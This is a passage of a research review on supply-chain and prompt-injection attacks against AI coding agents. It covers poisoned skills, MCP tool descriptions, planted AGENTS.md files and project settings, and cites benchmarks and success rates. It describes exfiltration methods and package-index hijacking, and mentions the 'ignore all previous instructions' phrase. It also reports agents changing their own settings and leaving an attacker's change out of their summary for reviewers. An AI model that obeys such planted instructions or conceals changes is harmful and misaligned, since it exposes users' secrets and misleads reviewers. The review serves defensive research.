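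An attacker can also leave harmful code in plain view without telling the agent to run it. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) put it in the code examples and configuration templates of a skill's documentation. Coding agents tend to copy such examples into the programs they write and then run. In one case from the paper, example code for processing PDF files also sends the passwords and keys in the computer's environment to an outside server.

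The team wrote 81 poisoned skills by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 expand the set to 1,070. They tested every skill in eight combinations of harness and model, with the same general request to process a file. The headline bypass rates of 11.6% to 33.5% include runs in which the agent wrote the malicious code but didn't run it. The agent executed the code in 2.3% to 27.1% of runs.

Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest execution rate for disguised payloads, at 25 of 1,070. It executed none of the payloads when the team phrased them as explicit commands, so the disguise raised the attacker's success rate against this combination by only 2.3 percentage points.

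The results for Codex are less certain because 61.0% of its runs with GPT-5.4 ended in technical errors, which the percentages count as failed attacks. Leaving those runs out raises its execution rate from 3.8% to 9.8%. OpenHands, an open-source harness that relied on the model itself to avoid unsafe actions in this test, had a similar problem with MiniMax-M2.5. Leaving out the runs that ended in errors raises the rate for that pairing from 25.5% to about 72%.

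GLM-4.7, another Chinese model, executed 2.4% of payloads in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues argue that a harness's protections are nearly redundant for a strongly trained model such as Sonnet 4.6, since it ran only five payloads in OpenHands that it had refused in Claude Code. But its overall execution rate was still more than four times as high in OpenHands, at 10.7%. Many of the additional payloads were probably ones that it had written out in Claude Code without running.

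Only one payload ran with all three models the team tested in Claude Code. The nine-line script added an attacker's server to the places where Python's package installer looks for software, and the models treated it as ordinary setup. Codex's sandbox limits where the agent can write, but Codex could create similar settings files within those limits because such files often belong in a project folder. The files remained after the session and could have affected every later installation. A scanner that checks skills without running them caught 90.7% of the poisoned skills, but 27 of the 1,070 got past both the scanner and the models' own safeguards. The harness developers confirmed four vulnerabilities the team reported and fixed two.

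### Harm in a later session

In *SkillHarm*, delaying the harm cut refusals from 25.3% to 2.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Kimi K2.6. *SkillHarm* attributes this to the step that changes the skill, which looks harmless when it happens and which the agent doesn't see together with the damage. This explanation fits Sonnet 4.6, which engaged with the payload in nearly three quarters of the runs with self-changing skills and almost never refused. It fits Opus 4.7 less well. Opus's refusals fell from 37.8% to 14.1%, but its engagement fell by a similar proportion, so it refused about the same share of the payloads it encountered.

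The results for self-changing skills are also narrower than those for fixed skills. They cover only 12 pairs of tasks and six skills, and every attack uses the same mechanism to rewrite the files.

In another version of the attack, the agent makes the change itself. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, left a skill's code clean but added instructions to its documentation that presented harmful edits to the code as a setup step. Five models built the behavior the attacker intended into the code in 18.7% to 43.7% of cases on average. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code averaged 19.0%, but its rate varied widely by type of behavior. It never added code that sent data to a remote server, while it added code that deleted local files in 46% of cases and code that slowed the skill down in 82%.

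Ordinary skills don't need to rewrite their own code while they run, so the team had the operating system make the skill's files read-only, which reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The same measure would probably stop the self-changing skills in *SkillHarm*, because they also depend on writing to the skill's folder. It would not stop code that is harmful from the start.

Lasting changes of this sort have appeared outside laboratories. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyzes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public skill registry. Most were conventional (609 delivered malware), and two accounts had published 81% of the total. But after a single activation, one skill made every later session fetch and run code the attacker controlled, even if the user never used the skill again.

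### Whether users or defenses notice

Users can't rely on task failures to detect an attack. In *SkillHarm*, Sonnet 4.6 completed 45.0% of tasks with clean skills and 45.1% with poisoned ones. Across six of the models, the agent completed the user's task in 48.1% of successful fixed attacks and 37.9% of successful self-changing ones. GPT-5.4 in Codex completed the task in 48.0% of its fixed runs, and the attack also succeeded in about nine out of ten of those completed runs.

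Opus 4.7 was the main exception. Its task completion fell from 61.4% with clean skills to 47.6% with poisoned ones, probably because an agent that rejects a suspicious skill also loses the skill's useful parts.

The team tested two commercial scanners and counted a detection only if the scanner flagged the injected content. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 55.6% of the fixed attacks and 68.8% of the self-changing ones when it ran on Opus 4.7, but only 21.5% and 5.2% when it ran on GPT-5.5. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, caught 7.4% and 9.9%.

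These attacks were difficult to detect. The agent that designed them could check its drafts with another detector and revise them until the serious warnings stopped. One attack, which needed no revision, changed the capitalization of department names in one of two files that the targeted agent was comparing, so that agent's report listed department changes that had never happened. A scanner would need information about the purpose of the comparison to detect anything wrong with that code.

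Warning the agent didn't help much either. The team added a message to its standing instructions telling it to read skills carefully and disregard anything malicious or in conflict with the user's task. Nearly all the agents they tested still carried out more than 70% of the attacks in both scenarios. That figure isn't comparable with the overall success rates because the team used only the most successful 30% of attacks for each kind of harm.

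A guardrail model, which decides whether to allow each of the agent's actions, caught more attacks but also stopped many other runs. In a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Terra as the guardrail missed 4% of the successful fixed attacks and 12% of the successful self-changing ones. It also blocked 42% and 40%, respectively, of the runs in which the attack had failed. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs, 26% and 14%, but missed 36% and 44% of the successful attacks. The team describes this as a trade-off between detection and disruption. But some of the blocks may have been justified, because an agent can begin to follow a poisoned skill even if the attack later fails.

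### Content that arrives after the review

Scanners and guardrails can examine only the files they receive, and the harmful part of an attack may be somewhere else at the time of the check. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), from Mozilla's program for finding security flaws in AI systems, 0DIN, showed this with a code repository. A developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent followed the setup notes, hit an error message that gave a command to run first, and ran it. The command started a script that fetched text from an internet record the attackers controlled and executed it. The attackers then had full use of the developer's account on that computer.

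The repository contained a script that would run whatever it fetched, but no malicious code. The model had no obviously suspicious instruction to ignore, since running a documented command to fix a setup error is part of a coding agent's job. The attackers could also change the payload at any time without touching the repository. The attack depended on the agent's cooperation, unlike project settings that run code before the model has read anything. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including the contents of its scripts and anything those scripts fetch. They show that the attack can work but give no success rate.

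As an experiment, the security company AIR published a skill that exploited the same weakness, and it reported on the skill in June 2026. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructed the case from AIR's report and the public files. The skill claimed to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. It told the agent to treat the tool's online documentation as the final authority, install whatever was missing, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. A careful author might give the same instructions for any new tool, but the documentation's address belonged to AIR, not Google.

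At first the link led to the genuine documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and a skill marketplace with about 36,000 stars on GitHub accepted it after a few days. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

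AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. No one else has confirmed that number, and the company was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The method doesn't depend on the number, though. Anthropic warns in its documentation that even a trustworthy skill can become dangerous if the outside content it relies on changes. Software libraries carry the same risk. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a script that doesn't specify the exact version of a library may install a malicious update months after a reviewer approved the script. Hoppe found AIR's skill still available in the marketplace's repository in September, three months after AIR had described the attack.

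## Poisoned tool descriptions, project files and settings

A user can open a skill's folder and read its instructions before an agent follows them. Tool descriptions from an MCP server are harder to check because the user often sees little more than the tools' names. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave the first public account of how an attacker could exploit this and named the method tool poisoning.

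In the company's demonstration, Cursor, a coding agent, connected to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained an instruction to read the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and pass it to the tool in an extra input field. Cursor followed the instruction. It first asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window hid the key, so the call looked like ordinary addition.

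### How a poisoned description differs from a poisoned result

A poisoned tool description can influence the model as soon as the harness loads it, so it can affect which tool the model chooses and what inputs it writes, whereas a poisoned tool result reaches the model only after the agent has called the tool.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a request to summarize a project report. A poisoned report contains an instruction to fetch a private key and send it to an outside address, which adds steps to the user's task. If the attacker instead poisons the description of the file-reading tool, the report is harmless, but the model uses the tool to read the private key rather than the report. The tool works as specified, and only the file location in the call is wrong.

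One tool's description can also change how the model uses another tool. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious server that offered only addition. The addition tool's description contained a rule that all email had to go to a certain address, supposedly to avoid a technical problem. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, it sent the message to the attacker. The attack worked because the model reads the descriptions from every connected server as part of one input. Cursor never had to call the malicious tool, so its log showed only the trusted tool.

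Approving a server once doesn't ensure its tool descriptions stay safe, because the owner can change them later. AIR used the same kind of delay when it replaced the web page its skill linked to.

### What MCPTox measured

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turned these demonstrations into a benchmark. Wang and colleagues collected 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each with an ordinary user request and a poisoned tool. The model received the poisoned description along with the descriptions of the server's real tools. An attack counted as successful only if the model called one of the real tools to do the harm, such as reading a key with the server's own file reader. They recorded the calls the model requested, but not the consequences of those calls.

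The average attack success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and a small Qwen model had the lowest, at 5.1%. The rate also depended on the type of attack:

- Changing an input to a trusted tool, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time.
- Demanding a harmful step before the poisoned tool's own function, such as telling the time, succeeded 36.7% of the time.
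- Setting a rule for other tools, such as reading a key before any file operation, succeeded 26.7% of the time.

Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious text. In another 18.9% of failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool. The benchmark counts these as failed attacks because the attacker wanted the model to use a trusted tool instead, but the description had still influenced the model.

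Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results for reasoning support this, since letting Qwen3 models reason before acting raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four sizes tested. The results for size are less consistent, as the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, with or without reasoning.

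Putting the malicious instruction inside a tag that marked it as important cut the success rate of input-changing attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 47.7% to 6.4%. Opening with an order to ignore all previous instructions instead raised the rate to 53.7%. Across all models, both additions raised the average rate by less than three percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have learned to distrust one common style of attack but not the malicious request itself.

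Attacks written for tool results rarely work when copied into tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues moved attacks from InjecAgent, the benchmark of poisoned tool results, into descriptions and tested them on Qwen3-8B. The copied attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it, while attacks written as descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.0% without it. A command in a tool result is the newest text in the model's input, but the same command in a description is one of many pieces of background information and doesn't specify when to act. Effective malicious descriptions add a condition and a reason, so they read like rules for using a tool.

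This comparison shows that a model's score on tool-result attacks is weak evidence of how it handles poisoned descriptions, because the two tests use differently written attacks. It can't show whether descriptions or results are more dangerous, which would have required running a well-designed attack of each kind on the same model.

*MCPSecBench* (2025) also tests the parts of the system around the model, including the server, the client program and the connection between them. One test case uses a client with a known flaw that lets a malicious server run commands on the user's computer, an attack that training the model can't prevent.

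### Tests on newer models

Newer models resist misleading descriptions better, though not uniformly. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tests attacks on WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents, and compares older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). In five conditions, the attack depended on how the description presented the tool. Its average success rate was 13 to 18 percentage points lower against the newer models in three of these conditions and the same in the other two. In two further conditions, the attack exploited the way websites register tools, and the newer models called the malicious tool 94% and 100% of the time.

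*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports a larger test in which the tools actually ran. The test combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. It did not cover finished products such as Claude Code and Codex. A decoy server acted as the attacker and recorded what reached it.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs, but this figure includes every run in which the agent issued the attacker's tool call. The decoy server received the secret, confirming theft, in only 12.1% of those successes, or about 2.8% of all runs. The figures also combine 26 scenarios that poison a tool description with 19 that use other channels, such as tool results.

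The framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions for attacks. Results varied far more by model. Attacks succeeded 49.7% of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Claude Fable 5.

Opus 4.8 also refused openly, citing the poisoned description in 223 of 530 runs (about 42%), compared with under 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MCPTox. The attacks were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newer Claude models have learned to recognize many poisoned descriptions. However, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the call.

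The low rates for Claude models come from a fixed set of attacks. Opus 4.8 also did well against that set, but it failed on roughly 89% of the requests it handled in Anthropic's coding test with the stronger adaptive attacker. Attackers can automatically refine poisoned descriptions too. Dai and colleagues improved theirs using an agent's responses and averaged a 95.3% success rate on another benchmark of tool attacks.

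Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected all five. They conclude that no one in the chain between protocol and model accepts responsibility for stopping these attacks.

### Malicious code in ordinary project files

An attacker can also poison the project that the agent works on, for example by taking over a contributor's account. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos) to measure how a user's choices affect the danger. The researchers took 20 real open-source projects and hid code in a build or test file. The hidden code sends data from the computer to an outside server. The attack works if the agent runs the project's code, which is often what the user asked for. This isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model has no planted instruction to ignore.

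The team combined four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request and three kinds of guidance (none, ordinary skills, and ordinary skills with added security rules). They ran each of the 48 combinations on all 20 projects with each of two versions of the hidden code, for a total of 1,920 runs. The agent was Codex with GPT-5.4, and it could do anything without asking permission. An attack counted as successful if the server received the data. A language model classified whether the agent had warned the user, and its labels largely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 192 runs.

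The table gives the results in percent. The last three columns are averages over the four phrasings.

| Task | ASR, all runs | Alerts, all runs | ASR, no skills | ASR, skills | ASR, skills and security rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5 | 9.4 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| Set up the project | 24.9 | 34.9 | 30 | 26 | 19 |
| Add a feature | 14.8 | 1.5 | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Fix a bug | 8.6 | 1.3 | 4 | 10 | 12 |

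Attacks succeeded more than five times as often when the user asked Codex to run the tests as when the user asked for a bug fix. Bug fixes call for more selective work, so the agent is less likely to run the poisoned file. The difference between testing and setup has another cause. In one project, Codex noticed a suspicious installation step during setup and warned the user before the step ran. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read the poisoned test file, treated it as part of the test harness, and kept fixing and rerunning the tests.

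Some attacks succeeded even though the model never saw the malicious code. In the testing runs without skills, Codex read the poisoned file 72.3% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those cases. That accounts for successful attacks in about 37% of these testing runs (0.723 × 51.3%), but the attack succeeded in 44.7% of them. The remaining 7.6 points must come from runs in which Codex ran the file without reading it. By the same calculation, about a fifth of successful attacks during testing and setup happened this way.

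Zhu and colleagues conclude that security rules make an agent warn the user more often but don't reliably stop the attack, often because the warning comes too late. Over all tasks, attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time with ordinary skills and 22.3% with security rules added, a difference that could be due to chance. Setup may be an exception, since adding the rules there raised the alert rate from about 31% to 43% and lowered the attack success rate from 26% to 19%. With only 160 runs in each condition, though, that drop could also be due to chance.

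Very short, vague requests lowered the success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. The paper's data fit its simpler explanation, that the agent does less. Codex completed fewer tasks, and in one example it ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the malicious code. The paper also suggests that such requests lead the agent to explore more and discover the poisoned files, but Codex read the poisoned file about as often as before.

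The harness had a larger effect. Without skills, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 22.6% of the time in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode. The rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was 6.6%, but the benchmark's automatic check recorded a completed task in none of its 610 runs, compared with 36.8% of Codex's runs. If Claude Code really was finishing so little, its attack success rate was low partly because it never ran some of the code.

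Attackers can also use a project's README file to get an agent to run something. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports success rates of up to 85% for instructions disguised as setup steps. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on agents that users had asked to check a project for security problems. The README recommended running a script as a routine check, and the script started the attacker's program. According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), the researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but the same files worked against GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. These models sometimes noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

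The Hacker News also notes that Claude Code had caught a more obvious attack, an instruction to delete all of a project's code. As with skills, attackers succeed much more often when they can revise the disguise. *Trojan Horse* used an automated attacker that adjusted its changes to a project based on the agent's response. Attacks that planted a backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time in every setting, after about five trials per project.

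### Planted instruction files

A coding agent should treat a README as data but follow a project instruction file such as AGENTS.md as standing guidance. When OpenAI used its automated attacker GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, it assumed that an attacker couldn't change a user's AGENTS.md. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer.

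Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an agent that tried to install a malicious package after following an instruction in a file that looked like a long set of engineering guidelines. Forever's software blocked the installation. The file was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user's approval, but nobody knew how this one had arrived.

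Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file in a folder that it doesn't trust, but it trusts Downloads if the user has worked there before. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex began by changing its own settings and then installed the package, whatever task Forever's researchers had given it in that folder. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the package. The settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would also have run the attacker's command. The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install the package.

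The researchers also wrote a CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code. They found Claude much harder to fool, and the attack that worked was quite different. The file asked for a small settings change that sent Claude Code's traffic through the attacker's server, which was presented as a company's internal gateway. Claude made the change about half the time, which exposed the user's login token. The two rates aren't a fair comparison of the products, because Codex and Claude Code received different files with different requests.

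Forever says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. The model can't tell from the file's name whether a colleague or a website put it there. But the results suggest that the file's content matters, because Codex refused the short request and Claude Code rejected some of the requested changes. A model can follow a project's coding style and still question an instruction to change its own settings.

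A project's dependencies can also plant instruction files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious code library, built by the company's security testers, that detected when it was running inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of a compromised library, which can already run code. That is true of the computer where the library runs, but the instruction file also led Codex to write the attacker's change into the user's own code and hide it from reviewers.

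### Commands that run before the model reasons

All the attacks above, except those through a flawed client, required the model to call a tool or run a command. Some features of coding agents make attacks possible without either.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes Clawsights, a real skill that offers to rank Claude Code users on a leaderboard. The skill collects the user's GitHub login token and uploads it. When Datadog ran the skill with the upload redirected to its own server, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the theft and refused.

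Datadog then moved the theft into a dynamic context command, one of the shell commands that Claude Code runs while it prepares a skill for the model. The harness ran the command and uploaded the token before the model received the skill. Opus 4.6 said it would not execute the skill, but by then even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could not have prevented the theft.

Model training still matters for skills without such commands, and here the newer model, Opus 4.7, did worse. In later tests, it consistently ran the redirected skill without identifying the theft. Datadog presents this as an observation from its own runs, not a general result about the model.

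Claude Code also loads skills from a project's own folder once the user has trusted the project, so the user doesn't have to install them. This includes skills in subfolders that a reviewer could easily miss.

Project settings can take effect even earlier. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI on a project that came with its own MCP server, which can be a program on the user's computer. The project's settings can both define and approve the server. All four agents started it as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder. It ran with the user's full privileges, outside any sandbox, before the model had received a request. Starting the server was enough to run the attacker's code, so the attack didn't need a poisoned tool description.

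Before the user trusts a project folder, Gemini CLI lists its MCP servers by name and Cursor CLI warns about MCP servers in general. Claude Code and Copilot CLI ask only whether the user trusts the folder. In all four, trusting the folder is the default answer, so pressing Enter once is enough to accept. Earlier versions of Claude Code warned that the project's MCP settings could run code and let the user trust the folder with those servers turned off.

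Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat it as a vulnerability because, in its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration. Adversa AI accepts that boundary but argues that the consent isn't informed, since the dialog doesn't mention that programs will start. Claude Code already handles a comparable setting more strictly. If a project's settings would turn off permission prompts, it shows a separate red warning that defaults to exiting. Anthropic's position also means that a user has to trust an unfamiliar project before an agent can check whether it's safe.

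Codex has the same weakness. It makes users review each hook, a command that runs automatically at a set point in a session, before it runs. Datadog Security Labs got around this in *Before the first prompt* (2026) by defining an MCP server instead, which Codex started as soon as the user trusted the project. In Claude Code, Datadog used a project setting to replace Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, with its own program. Claude Code calls Git automatically at startup, so it ran Datadog's program. Neither attack needed the model to respond or the user to approve a command.

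The trust dialog does not appear on the servers that companies use to build and test software automatically. Claude Code's official tool for GitHub runs without a user present and turns on a project's MCP servers by itself. If a company runs Claude Code on a version of a project that includes an outsider's proposed change, the outsider could run code on the company's server, with access to any passwords and keys it holds.

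Criminals already use related methods. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to open and trust malicious projects, which then ran code through a feature of the Visual Studio Code editor. It also describes three malicious packages that added hooks to Claude Code that ran the attacker's code every time the developer reopened the project.

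## Why resistance may not carry over from data to skills and tools

Models trained to resist prompt injection still act on many poisoned skills and tool descriptions. One possible reason is that training teaches them to ignore instructions in data, which gives them little guidance on text they are supposed to follow. Attack success rates alone can't confirm this, because tests on skills and tests on data also differ in their attacks, tasks and harnesses.

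### The right response in three cases

Suppose an attacker wants a coding agent to upload a project's files to an outside server. The attacker can type the request, hide it in a web page or a bug report, or put it in a skill or tool description that somebody else installs.

When the user asks for an upload, the agent should normally comply, since users are allowed to upload their own files. It should refuse if the request breaks a higher-ranked rule, such as a system message that forbids uploads. The agent can tell when to refuse from the conflict between the two messages, and training rewards the right response directly. IH-Challenge, for example, rewards the model for following the higher-ranked rule and penalizes it for refusing a permitted request.

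When a bug report contains a request, the agent should use the information about the bug and ignore the request. The markers around the tool result show that the user didn't write it. Meta SecAlign, Google's adversarial training and GPT-Red all reward the model for ignoring such requests. This works well as a general rule, though the agent sometimes should follow instructions in a tool result, such as a README's build commands.

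When a skill contains the upload request, the agent should follow the rest of the skill and decline the upload unless the user or their organization has authorized it. The markers don't separate the malicious line from the legitimate ones around it, so the agent has to judge the upload by the user's task, any policy it has received, and the likely consequences. Similarly, the agent should accept what a tool description says about the tool's inputs but not follow an instruction in it to read a private key first.

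The published training methods don't clearly reward this selective response. In *SecPO*, which presents a successor to Meta SecAlign, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three goals for a defense: the model can disregard injected text, treat it as material to work on (for example, by translating it), or follow it only when it is consistent with the trusted prompt. They train the model to disregard injected text, and call reliable selective obedience an open problem. They also warn that an instruction can be relevant to the user's task without being authorized.

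### What a rule based on source cannot do

The backup line that Schmotz and colleagues added to a presentation skill tells the agent to upload every edited file to a certain server. The agent should obey it at a company that owns the server and requires backups, but not at one that forbids such uploads, even though the skill and the line are identical in both cases.

Suppose the agent follows a rule that depends only on where an instruction comes from, and let *p* be the probability that it carries out an instruction from an installed skill. Because the source is the same, *p* is the same at both companies. Given 100 authorized instructions and 100 forbidden ones, the expected number of correct responses is

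100*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100

Suppose an agent receives 100 authorized and 100 forbidden instructions and obeys each with the same probability *p*. On average it handles 100 of the 200 correctly, whatever the value of *p*. It gets only the authorized ones right if it always obeys, only the forbidden ones if it always refuses, and about 50 of each if it obeys half the time.

If an agent can't tell authorized instructions from malicious ones, it will be right most often by treating every instruction as the more common kind. For example, if 990 of 1,000 instructions are authorized, obeying all of them makes the agent right 99% of the time but lets every attack succeed.

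A rule that considers the wording doesn't help here, because the wording is also the same. The agent needs information about what the user or organization has authorized.

The policy experiment in *SKILL-INJECT* shows how much models use that information. If a model carries out a share *a* of authorized instructions and a share *f* of forbidden ones, it gets

100*a* + 100(1 − *f*) = 100 + 100(*a* − *f*)

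out of 200 right. By this count, the results that Schmotz and colleagues report give GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini about 130 correct responses, GPT-5.2 about 115 and Opus 4.5 about 94. The other eight models fall between 106 and 129. Most models therefore took some account of the policy, but all were much closer to the 100 of a source-based rule than to a perfect 200. Some of the shortfall may come from the vague wording of the forbidding policies.

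The argument is weaker for actions that are almost never authorized, such as deleting all of a user's files. A model could reject these from the text alone if the text reveals what they do. More detailed source labels could also help. For example, a harness could mark which skills come from a company's own staff, though the company might still allow an upload in one project and forbid it in another.

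The argument also doesn't apply to a full instruction hierarchy, in which the agent compares the content of the instructions. Under the definition that Guo and colleagues use, the agent ignores the backup line if a system message clearly forbids the upload and follows the line if the message authorizes the upload. In principle, this gets all 200 cases right. But if no higher-ranked message mentions uploads, the line conflicts with nothing, so under the same definition the agent should follow it.

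The training target in *SecPO* is closer to a pure source-based rule. For an input with an injection, the model should respond as the original model would if the injection were absent:

π(*y* | *x* with injection) = π₀(*y* | *x* without injection)

Training an agent to act as if an embedded instruction were absent is right for a web page. For the line about backups, it also works at a company that forbids uploads, but at a company that requires them, it would teach the agent to ignore a rule it should follow. A developer could train on both cases, but each example would have to include the policy that decides between them.

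### Four possible causes

The argument shows that recognizing the source isn't enough, but models may fail for other reasons, and the studies of skills suggest several more specific ones.

If the cause is the authority agents give to skills, an instruction should succeed more often in a skill than in an ordinary document. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found this pattern on a platform that simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal. Their automated attacker consistently succeeded more often when it poisoned skills or tools than when it poisoned the environment, which includes emails and documents. But the size of the difference depended on the harness. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, was much less vulnerable to poisoned tools than agents built with OpenAI's or Google's development kits.

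*SkillHarm* offers a closer comparison because its attacks on skill documents take several forms. Some put the malicious instruction in the skill's own text, while others have the skill send the agent to an added PDF with the instruction in white text on a white background. The PDF version succeeded less often against all six models in the breakdown. The success rate fell from 19.2% to 5.5% for Opus 4.7, from 89.4% to 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 62.3% to 11.8% for Qwen-3.6 27B. This fits the authority explanation, but hidden text may also look suspicious, and some agents probably never opened the PDF. When the added file was an ordinary text document, GPT-5.4's rate was 93.3%, slightly higher than when the instruction was in the skill's own text. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have given a file that the skill pointed to as much authority as the skill itself.

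Authority can't be the whole explanation, because models reject some instructions in skills. None of the ten models that Jia and colleagues tested carried out explicit malicious commands written into SKILL.md.

That result supports a different explanation, that resistance fails when nothing looks out of place. If so, attacks should succeed more often when the harmful action resembles the agent's current work. In *SkillHarm*'s fixed scenario, attacks that falsified the agent's output succeeded 72.3% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, compared with 31.4% for attacks that sent data to an outsider. Falsifying a report involves the same steps as writing one, whereas sending data out adds a visible step. Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen-3.6 27B showed the same pattern, but both GPT models were more vulnerable to data theft.

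*SecPO* provides evidence from outside skills. In one case, the user asks an agent to diagnose a patient, and the injected text asks for a wrong but plausible diagnosis. Chen, Peng and colleagues identified 481 cases in which the injection was similarly close to the user's task. Their training lowered the attack success rate against the model Qwen3.6-27B in these cases from 58.8% to 12.3%, a reduction of about 79%. Their totals imply that the rate in the other 1,357 cases fell from about 48% to 6%, a reduction of about 88%. The training was therefore less effective against injections close to the user's task, but it still stopped most of them.

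Hiding harm in code should help attackers most against models that often refuse malicious text, since those models have the most resistance to lose. The results in *SkillHarm* fit this prediction. Both Claude models refused far more often than the other models in the breakdown, and moving the harm from text into a new script raised their attack success rates the most. The results also suggest that agents weren't reading the scripts. Some attacks put the harmful code directly in an existing script, while others made that script load it from a second file. If agents had checked the first script for harm, the second file should have made the harm harder to spot. But the success rates were similar, at 86.7% and 89.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 71.1% and 68.1% for Opus 4.7, though each figure comes from fewer than 50 attacks.

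Since the model runs the script without reading it, this failure says little about whether resistance to malicious text carries over to skills.

If delaying the harm to a later session makes agents less careful, they should refuse less often, and attacks should succeed more often once an agent uses the poisoned file. *SkillHarm* supports only the first prediction. Refusals fell for most models, but this success rate rose clearly only for Sonnet 4.6, barely changed for Opus 4.7, and fell for the other six models. The immediate and delayed attacks use different tasks, and a delayed attack has more steps that can go wrong, which could hide a real effect of delay. On current evidence, delay makes attacks less noticeable but doesn't explain why so many succeed.

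### Rival explanations

Ambiguous test cases could make models look more vulnerable than they are. When no policy covers the backup line, obeying it may be reasonable. In *SKILL-INJECT*, agents carried out 42.5% of contextual injections without a policy and 30.3% when a policy forbade them, averaged over the eleven models. By this rough estimate, prohibiting the action prevented less than a third of the successful injections. Clearer prohibitions might have prevented more, but ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the failures, especially since several models also carried out more than 40% of the plainly harmful instructions.

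Differences in attack strength are harder to rule out. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with the older Meta SecAlign method and tested it with instructions hidden in data. At least one of six simple templates succeeded in 2.9% of cases, while an attacker that could revise its text up to 800 times succeeded in 93.7%. The model and the channel were the same in both tests, so a better attacker with more attempts can produce a gap as large as any between tests on data and tests on skills.

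In *DTap*, the attacker chose both the wording and the location of each attack to suit a particular goal. This weakens the comparison between skills and emails, because the attacks in skills may have been better than those in emails. Using identical wording doesn't fully solve the problem, since attacks that Wang and colleagues copied from tool results into tool descriptions almost never worked.

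Harnesses can also cause failures that look like failures of training. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw with five models on a real virtual machine connected to test accounts. Strangers in group chats asked the agent to do things such as transfer cryptocurrency or turn off the firewall. All 15 of these attacks succeeded against every model, even though the sender had no permission to message the agent privately. The harness was at least partly responsible because it passed group messages to the model labeled as user messages, so even a model that had learned the instruction hierarchy perfectly could have obeyed the strangers.

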